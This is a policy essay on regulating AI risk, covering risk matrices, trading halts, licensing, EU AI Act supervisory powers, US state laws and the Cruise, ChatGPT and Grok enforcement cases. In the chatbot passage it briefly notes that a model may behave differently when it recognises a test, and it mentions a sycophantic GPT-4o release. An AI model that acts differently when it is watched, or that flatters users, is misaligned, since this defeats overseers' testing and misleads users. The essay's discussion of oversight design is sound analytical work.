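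The result is worse if likely faults tend to cost little and unlikely ones a lot. Suppose that for every fault, the probability plus the cost in millions of euros is 0.75, as it is for these two. A fault with a low rating then has an expected loss of at least 125,000 euros, and one with a medium rating has less than that. Whenever two faults have different ratings, the bank ranks them in the wrong order, so it would do better by choosing at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI faults may well follow this pattern, with many trivial errors and a few rare disasters. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, adds that ranking errors are possible even when probability and impact are unrelated.

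Kaplan and Garrick would object to ranking risks by expected loss at all. But most other ways of weighing probability against damage would have the same problem, because dividing each into only two categories preserves so little information.

Krafft and colleagues' matrix could misplace systems for the same reason. The best reply is that choosing a tool takes less knowledge than ranking risks. Suppose that keeping logs costs an employer 20,000 euros a year, and that the logs would prevent a million euros of harm if a serious fault appeared. The logs are worth keeping if the chance of such a fault is above 2% a year. Two experts who put that chance at 5% and 30% disagree widely about the risk, but should agree that the logs are worth keeping. But if their estimates were 1% and 5%, they would disagree about the logs too.

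Sometimes severity alone is enough to decide how much human oversight a system needs. In an example published by Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, a company recommends products to customers, who decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability of harm "may be high or low", but the severity is low, so the company lets the system run without human intervention and reviews that decision regularly. If the system keeps promoting sugary drinks to certain customers and concern about diabetes grows, the company may have to adjust it.

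The objection is right that some analysis is necessary, but lawmakers don't have to wait for a complete one, because a classification can be revised. Revision works better for removing requirements than for adding them, however. An authority can drop a duty to keep logs at any time, but it can't recover last year's logs if nobody kept them. When the right class is in doubt, lawmakers should require the tools that nobody can add later, and leave expensive measures such as a full audit until there is a reason for them.

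### Stopping a system before anyone knows the cause

Stock exchanges have long used tools that don't require anyone to identify the cause of a problem. American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless the day's trading is nearly over. If the fall reaches 20%, they close for the rest of the day. The exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic was spreading, although regulators had approved these thresholds in 2012 without a pandemic in mind.

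Thresholds can be set at the wrong level. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide halt then in force. But an automatic pause at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. Regulators later lowered the market-wide thresholds and added pauses for individual shares.

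A kill switch stops one company's system instead of the whole market. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital made a mistake while installing new software, and its system sent out millions of unintended orders. Staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. With a switch that cancelled all orders and blocked new ones, staff could have stopped the losses before looking for the cause. EU rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

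An automatic halt can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if they fell 7%. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

Halts are also harder to design for most AI systems than for stock markets. A share index is a single number that everyone can see at once, whereas a hiring system may discriminate for months without any such number changing. Somebody has to choose what to measure and collect the data. The deployer also needs a fallback, since a hospital can't stop diagnosing patients when it turns off its software.

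### Approval before use

Proposals for licensing would stop a dangerous system before it reaches anyone. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal law could not deal with the harms of complex algorithms, and proposed a specialist agency that could review the most dangerous ones before they went on sale. Malgieri and Pasquale, in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would require developers to show, before anyone used a high-risk system, that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2020) wanted technologies that could do significant harm to be tested and certified before use, and opposed letting operators assess their own high-risk systems.

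The strength of licensing is that providers, rather than the people their systems affect, bear the consequences when a system's risks are unknown. If nobody knows whether a hiring system discriminates, a licensing authority can keep it off the market until the provider finds out. Without licensing, job applicants bear the risk until one of them can prove discrimination. The Dutch benefits affair and the Epic sepsis model also support licensing, because an outside examiner could have demanded the checks that were missing in both cases.

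The best objection is that examiners can test only for faults they have thought of, and that a licence soon becomes outdated. Müller and colleagues note that if a system keeps changing during use, nobody can guarantee that it will keep working as correctly as it did when certified. Requiring a new licence for every change would solve that problem but could delay repairs. If OpenAI had needed approval to restore the old version of GPT-4o, people would have received sycophantic answers for longer. A law could exempt the return to an earlier approved version, but an urgent repair may require a new version.

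Licensing is therefore a good opportunity to secure later powers, though it doesn't replace them. A provider is most willing to build a test interface when it can't sell its system without one. Malgieri and Pasquale's requirement that a system be correctable could be used to secure these powers.

### Duties on management

Coglianese and Crum (2025) reject fixed rules in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* because they think AI is too varied and changes too fast for lawmakers to prescribe its path in advance. They prefer management-based regulation, which requires companies to study the risks of their own systems, plan how to control those risks and keep monitoring them. This approach leaves room to explore new uses of AI, but it protects the public only if someone actively oversees the systems.

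BaFin, the German financial supervisor, takes a similar approach. It can object to algorithms when a company applies for authorisation or during ongoing supervision, but it doesn't approve them in general. Its *Big data and artificial intelligence* sets out what BaFin expects of management. Senior managers are responsible for decisions made with algorithms, and must have enough technical knowledge to understand them. The company should explain in writing why it chose a complex model over a simpler one. Someone who didn't build the model should validate it, or at least review the validation, before the company uses it.

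Management must also decide in advance what will prompt a new validation, such as an economic shock or a systematic change in the input data. An insurer that monitors driving needs a plan for when the technology fails, such as offering a general discount in the meantime. Neither duty requires the company to predict the particular shock or failure.

This approach also avoids having to define AI. *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (Folberth, Jahnel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 73 academic articles on regulating AI and found complaints about vague terminology in a third of them. BaFin considers it impossible to separate AI clearly from traditional statistics, so it concentrates on algorithms that are complex, frequently recalibrated and highly automated.

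The main weakness of management-based regulation is that a company can produce the documents without reducing the risk. This is most likely when the harm falls on other people. A bank's managers have good reason to look for faults that cause credit losses, but much less reason to look for unfair refusals. The Dutch tax authorities had a reason not to look for harm. The approach therefore depends on supervisors with the skill to find a bad plan and the power to object to it. Coglianese and Crum's argument is strongest against detailed technical rules, which can become outdated quickly, and weaker against a general duty to keep logs, which is useful whatever the technology does.

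### A hiring system and a chatbot

Suppose an employer buys a system that scores job applications and rejects those with low scores. Krafft and colleagues would put it in class 2. Applicants can't choose which system assesses them, and they can't see how it treated others.

The employer has to start keeping logs before launch. For each application, it should record the information the system received, the score, the model version and what the employer then did. Suppose the system shortlists 20 of 200 women and 30 of 200 men. If the two groups were equally qualified and the system treated them alike, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eight. With the same rates among 2,000 women and 2,000 men, chance would produce the gap less than one time in 100,000. The authority can't assemble 4,000 records from complaints. It also needs to know which applicants are women, so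 the employer has to ask applicants and keep their answers from the scoring model.

The authority also needs test access, for example to check whether changing only the name on an application changes its score. The provider must build the interface for these tests and keep old versions of the model, so that the version that rejected people last year can still be tested. The employer's contract with the provider should allow such tests, or the two may argue about trade secrets while the system continues to reject people.

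To withdraw the system, the employer needs staff who can read applications. It should also keep applicants' contact details for a time, so that it can reconsider people it wrongly rejected. That will help only if there are still jobs to fill, so the employer should check shortlisting rates regularly rather than wait for a complaint. A full audit can come later if the logs and old versions still exist, but penalties have to be set beforehand, because a law usually can't punish conduct that was legal at the time.

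A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit into one class. Writing a birthday poem belongs in class 0, but advising someone whether to stop taking a medicine could belong in class 3, and nobody can list all the uses in between. Users can often switch to another chatbot, but they may be unable to judge the medical advice they get. The model is also very complex and its answers usually reach people unchecked, so the scope for agency loss is wide. Auditing every use as if it were a medical device would be excessive. A sensible compromise is to require the basic tools from the provider and apply stricter rules to deployers with dangerous uses, such as a hospital that uses the model to assess patients.

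Logging is harder for a chatbot because conversations can be very private. The provider could keep a random sample for a limited time, remove identifying details, and record the model version and standing instructions used. It must choose the sample size in advance. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any cases, while a sample of a million would contain about ten. If the chatbot can also act as an agent, the provider should log each action it takes, since the conversation may not show what it did.

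The authority needs test accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The authority could also have the provider replay sampled conversations on a new version of the model, as OpenAI's researchers did, but only if the provider has kept the sample.

To withdraw a faulty version, the provider needs a working older one, and businesses that have built products on the model need a fallback. For an agent, the provider must also be able to cancel pending actions, much as a trading firm cancels its orders, and revoke the agent's access to other systems. The provider can do all this only while it controls the servers that run the model. If lawmakers want to keep the power to withdraw a model, they therefore have to decide in advance whether the provider may publish it for anyone to download.

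## Powers that current laws give to supervisors

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies mainly on providers to analyse their own systems before launch, but it also gives supervisors powers to deal with risks that this analysis misses. Supervisors can make little use of many of these powers yet, because an amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws that mainly help officials learn about dangerous models rather than stop them.

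### Analysis before launch

The Act's most detailed rules apply to high-risk systems. Some are part of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used for particular purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system before launch. These include risks from the system's interaction with its surroundings, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65*. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Under this limit, a software supplier in the Dutch childcare benefits affair might have complied without analysing the harsh repayment rules, because it could not have changed them.

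The provider must then complete a conformity assessment under Article 43. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the listed purposes, including hiring and credit. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need to be assessed by an outside body unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own sector's law.

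Smuha (2025) argues in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress. A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even if the Act lists the system's purpose as high-risk. The provider must record its reasons before launch, and an authority can ask to see them. Systems that profile people, such as credit models, can't use this exception.

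Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses AI for hiring. A bank would have to describe how it will use its model, whom the model may harm and how, and what the bank will do if that happens. It must then notify the authority of the results. The plan for dealing with harm is especially useful, because a good complaints procedure in that plan also works for harms that the assessment did not list.

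### Learning what went wrong

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after launch, following a written plan. The duty excludes sensitive data from police and other law-enforcement users, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* notes, so providers may learn least about some of the most intrusive systems. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the plan, but the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. Providers can then fit the plan to their own organisation, but a supervisor may struggle to compare ten banks that each chose what to measure.

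Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authority, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

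*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists early detection of risks as one purpose of serious incident reports. These reports should work well for visible accidents, but they will work less well for discrimination, which applicants and providers may both fail to notice.

The European Commission's *Article 74* lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, ask for evidence when they suspect a problem. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Where its task requires it, the authority gets full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and test data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the data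 and documentation have failed to establish this.

One criticism of Article 74 is that access to data sets does not normally include a right to query the model. The article mentions programming interfaces only as a way to access the documents and data. An authority with a bank's training data could see who applied for loans in the past and who repaid them, but could not test the model with two invented applications that differ only in the postcode.

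Whether an examiner can query the model also matters for technical reasons. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that SHAP and LIME, the two most common methods for explaining a single decision, work by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the output changes. By default, SHAP needs about 500 extra queries for each decision and LIME about 5,000. An examiner who can't query the model could train an imitation and study that instead, but different imitations lead to different explanations, so a provider could dispute the result.

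Rawal and colleagues propose a method that needs only records of inputs and outputs to learn how much each piece of information helps to predict what the system did. In a test on court rulings, the passages it identified as important matched human annotators' choices about as well as SHAP's did (0.77 against 0.74, where random choice scored 0.47). An authority would still need the system's actual outputs, which a training set may not contain. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, so an authority could ask for those. The method shows which details go along with a refusal, but it doesn't show what would have happened if one detail had been different.

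Authorities have other ways to test a system. EU product law lets them acquire samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 allows them to do so remotely. An authority could probably use this power to open an ordinary account with a chatbot, but not to test a model that a bank built for itself. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask the authority to organise a test when the documents are not enough. But national authorities seem to lack a general right to test models, since the Omnibus gives the AI Office, a part of the Commission, a power to order access to AI systems "in addition" to the powers of a national authority.

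### Orders to correct or withdraw a system

The European Commission's *Article 79* applies when a national authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The system need not be high-risk. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the AI Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the operator (for example the provider or deployer) to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days.

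If the operator fails to do so, the authority must itself restrict or ban the system in its country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited use of AI. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

The 15 days begin only after the evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline. This process may be quick enough for a credit model whose losses build up slowly, but it would be far too slow for a fault like the one at Knight Capital, so the operator of a system that fast needs its own means of stopping it.

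Article 79 also depends on finding a breach. Article 82 addresses this limitation by covering high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The authority must evaluate the system and consult the relevant fundamental rights body before it can require the operator to remove the risk within a set period. The European Commission then decides whether the order is justified.

Suppose a bank's model meets every requirement, but customers respond to its credit offers in a way nobody expected, and thousands fall into unmanageable debt. Under Article 82, the authority would not have to show that the provider should have foreseen this. The Article 82 power comes closer than any other in the Act to the proposal that lawmakers should prepare for unforeseen risks.

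The main gap in Article 82 of the EU AI Act is that it covers only high-risk systems. If a general chatbot complies with the few rules that apply to it but still harms people unexpectedly, neither Article 79 nor Article 82 clearly allows a national authority to order a correction. The authority might be able to use consumer or product safety law instead.

Fines apply only to breaches. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, 15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and 7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two figures. People can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

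### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models for the whole EU. Its powers to enforce the rules on these models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves. Article 91 lets it request documents and information from providers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model if it has not received enough information to judge compliance. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It can do this without suspecting that the provider has broken a rule, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists.

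Evaluators can get much deeper access to these models than Article 74 gives national authorities to a credit model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the European Commission can ask for the model's weights, the servers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. With the weights, evaluators could use methods like the one Angell and colleagues developed for estimating the probability of rare harmful answers. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to train its next model on the test questions.

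Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, if an evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the European Commission's first choice, with formal powers available if these are not enough. Dialogue may produce better information than a legal dispute would, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a private discussion has solved a problem.

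In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. If a dangerous model appears to comply with every rule, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93, and it is unclear how much that article would allow it to do.

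Agents are difficult to fit into this structure. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits at launch, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party's role is clear. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but the example shows that a good result in one office can be a poor predictor of the result in another. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so Article 82 may not cover them.

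### Adding new dangers to the law

Article 7 lets the Commission keep the list of high-risk uses up to date by adding uses that are at least as risky as those already on it. The Commission must review the list every year (European Commission, 2025). However, as Smuha points out, it can add uses only within the existing eight areas. It could add a new kind of hiring tool, for instance, but probably not a dating app that exposes its users to stalkers. Adding an area takes new legislation, and Article 112 requires the Commission to assess regularly whether new areas are needed.

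New bans also need legislation. The Act originally did not specifically ban "nudification" apps, which create fake intimate images of real people. Lawmakers added a ban in the Digital Omnibus, citing changes in technology and society since the Act's adoption. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

A provider that didn't intend its system for this purpose still breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without much technical skill and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider must therefore anticipate the misuse before launch, and its safeguards must both prevent it and correct any cases that people observe or report afterwards. But lawmakers could write this rule only once they knew what the harm was, and by then the apps had spread widely.

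### What the Omnibus postponed and moved

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed purposes and from August 2027 for regulated products. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them mainly because the technical standards that explain how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late.

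The Omnibus postponed the article that defines high-risk systems. It did not postpone the chapter on monitoring, incident reports and enforcement, but much of that chapter concerns those systems. Until the postponed rules apply, an authority that discovers a discriminatory hiring system will probably have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection and equal treatment. Read literally, the Omnibus also postpones the Commission's power to extend the high-risk list.

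The rules will apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. The provider may go on selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

This exemption protects companies from having to redesign products they have already sold. But a system can become more dangerous without being redesigned, much as the LendingClub models' predicted probabilities became inaccurate without any change to the models.

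Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery mainly under machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law, including monitoring and incident reports, by August 2028. They made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises a similar chatbot that a start-up builds on the same model.

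National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a system that the Office supervises. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. For comparison, OpenAI released and withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within about a week.

Under its new powers over these systems, the Office can inspect business premises, question staff, and order an operator to keep data that it might otherwise delete. If an operator resists, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the operator's average daily income or turnover.

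Another change may help deployers monitor their own systems. A bank can't measure whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group if data protection law forbids it to record ethnicity. The Omnibus allows deployers to process such sensitive data, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't oblige them to look for it.

### American states and Britain

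The three American state laws apply to developers of the most capable models and mainly address catastrophes. They don't cover a bank's credit model, for example. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, so officials may learn of problems that a company would rather not disclose.

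New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also publish their safety frameworks.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. These audits could fill an important gap, because a published framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. An annual audit may still come too late for a model released soon after the previous audit, and a company with an undemanding framework may pass easily.

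All three state laws give officials information they would otherwise lack, but less than EU supervisors can demand. The Commission can require access to a model and its weights, whereas the states rely mostly on reports from developers or, in Illinois, auditors. The difference is larger when a model has to be stopped. California's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer breaks SB 53, but the law doesn't authorise officials to order a dangerous model off the market, so they would have to persuade the developer to withdraw it or find another legal basis.

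New York's fines are also smaller than the EU's. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Britain has no general AI law. Regulators for data protection, finance, medicine and other fields apply their existing powers to AI, and the government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with developers. This arrangement can work when a harm falls within one regulator's field, such as unfair lending. It is weaker for a general-purpose model whose dangers span many fields, because there may be no regulator with clear authority over its developer. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for an international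 agreement on human control of AI, with independent checks and disclosure of incidents. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants such principles to come before a British AI bill.

### Approving changes in advance

Supervisors can also decide before launch which later changes a provider may make without new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for AI medical devices through predetermined change control plans, for which Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Other changes may need a new review.

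Suppose the maker of a sepsis model wants to retrain it on each hospital's patients. The maker's plan could allow this only if the new version ranks recent local patients at least as well as the old one and doesn't produce more false alarms. The maker could then adapt the model within weeks.

The AI Act contains a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after launch. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

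Change plans partly address the objection that licensing delays repairs. They don't cover the repair of an unexpected fault unless that repair is one of the planned changes. A supervisor could reduce this problem by asking every maker to include in its plan a return to the previous version.

### Who makes the political choices

Broad powers help supervisors deal with unexpected dangers because lawmakers don't have to name each one. But this breadth also raises a constitutional objection. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) argues that the EU's rules on systemic risk, in both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms), leave political decisions to the Commission and to companies.

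EU law lets the legislature delegate only clearly defined powers to other bodies. Palumbo concludes from the case law that the legislature itself must settle controversial conflicts between interests and set out the basis for serious interference with fundamental rights. In one case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the legislature must decide what powers coast guards have to restrict the liberty of people they intercept at sea.

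Systemic risk seems to fail this test, because it covers contested values that the legislature has not defined. For example, a provider required to reduce its chatbot's risk to democratic debate might stop the chatbot from arguing for any political party, which would limit what users can ask for and read. The provider would propose this restriction and the Commission would judge whether it was enough, though no parliament would have voted on it. Palumbo warns that such arrangements make arbitrary decisions more likely, weaken the separation of powers and make public policy less transparent.

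The objection is strong for orders that depend on ideas like harm to "society as a whole", but much weaker for the power to inspect a credit model's training data, because an inspector can collect facts without deciding which values should prevail. Lawmakers who take the objection seriously can therefore give authorities wide powers to investigate and narrower powers to restrict.

The AI Act and its implementing rules contain several safeguards that partly address Palumbo's concerns. Supervisors can use many of the powers only under a defined condition, such as "sufficient reason" to suspect a risk. When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. Before it fines a provider of a general-purpose model, it must present its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and let the provider see the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice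 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission's power to change the high-risk list also has limits. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a change within three months or revoke the power. The power lasts five years but renews automatically unless one of them objects, so it could continue without real debate.

These safeguards make it harder for an authority to act secretly or without evidence. They do less to resolve the vagueness that concerns Palumbo, because a court also needs a standard for judging whether a risk to society is serious enough. California's law is more precise because it defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. This threshold leaves officials less room for political judgement,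 but it excludes discrimination, damage to elections and most of the other harms that people disagree about.

Time limits could let an authority act quickly while keeping it under democratic control. The authority could stop a system on fairly thin evidence, but the order would expire after a few weeks unless a court or legislature confirmed it. The Commission's rules on interim measures against general-purpose models set no such limit.

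## How supervisors have used their powers

In three cases since 2023, authorities have used powers that lawmakers wrote before anyone knew of each problem. Where an authority could order an immediate halt, that power worked quickly. Authorities had more difficulty finding out what had happened and keeping a penalty in force.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

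The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits, met the company the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and did not mention the second movement. The DMV heard about it from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that the company's staff had tried to play the whole video but had trouble with the internet connection, and that they had not pointed out the second movement.

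The DMV's regulations let it suspend a permit if the vehicles' performance shows that they are unsafe, or if the company has misrepresented safety information, so it did not need a specific rule about pulling over with a person under the car. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the faults before the DMV would lift it. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the company could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

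Cruise said the same day that it would stop all driverless operations in San Francisco, KQED reported. So the order quickly removed the danger from these cars once the DMV issued it. But for 11 days the DMV lacked the most important part of the evidence, and it might have waited longer if the other agency had said nothing. A duty to hand over complete recordings within a day or two of a serious accident would have helped more than a stronger power to suspend.

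A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, had allowed Cruise to expand its service that August. San Francisco had asked the commission to make driverless cars meet safety requirements first, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A test of the cars' behaviour after a collision might have found the fault, if the testers had thought to include a person trapped under the car.

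### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of subscribers' card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March, its president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users there in response, as IRIS Legal Observations reported.

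The power came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared. It let the Garante act ten days after the bug and raise wider objections at the same time. The Garante found that OpenAI had not properly informed people that it used their data, and appeared to have no legal basis for using that data to train its models. ChatGPT also produced false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages.

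The Garante issued the order before it had asked OpenAI any questions. It sent its first request for information on 4 April, and OpenAI answered on 19 May, three weeks after the service had returned. OpenAI enclosed its assessment of the risks to people's data, the first draft of which dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch.

The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object, and ask users their age. It also had to let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and ChatGPT was available in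 Italy again that day (ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023)).

The order solved some of these problems better than others. People in Italy got an explanation and a form for objecting. But OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements, and the first age check relied on what users typed in. In September, OpenAI proposed having an outside company verify ages. One of that company's methods estimated age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, so it could easily let a 12-year-old past a minimum age of 13.

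Punishment took much longer and was eventually annulled. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases, and the Irish data protection authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. It had already suspended the decision a year earlier, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

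The Garante had tried to keep jurisdiction over the breaches it considered finished and send the continuing ones to Ireland. The court objected that judges would then have to analyse each breach before deciding which authority was competent. The objection is fair, but *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) identifies a serious drawback in the ruling. Ireland may have no authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there, in which case nobody can punish it. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no office in the EU. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could escape all their pending fines by opening an office there.

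The ruling did not affect the urgent provisional order of 2023. OpenAI changed its behaviour within a month of that order, but three years after the bug it had still not paid a fine. Lawmakers who want penalties to work therefore have to decide which authority has jurisdiction if a company moves during the case.

### The Grok investigations

Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or nearly so. Many of the pictures were public, so the authorities didn't need an incident report to learn of them. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, demanded an explanation from X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, partly to find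 out whether X had assessed the risks before adding the tool.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ofcom soon met a limit in its powers. Ofcom could examine whether X had dealt with the risk of people coming across illegal AI-made pictures on the network, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them. Parliament had written the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for services where one user encounters what another has posted, so the law could treat the same picture differently depending on where someone made it. The DMV's power, by contrast, depended on whether the vehicles were safe, and covered whatever they did.

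The Garante used a milder power. After complaints about deepfakes, it issued a warning to users of tools that can imitate a real person's voice or appearance, naming Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff as examples (Garante Privacy, 2026). Such a warning may deter some users, but it doesn't require the provider to change the tool.

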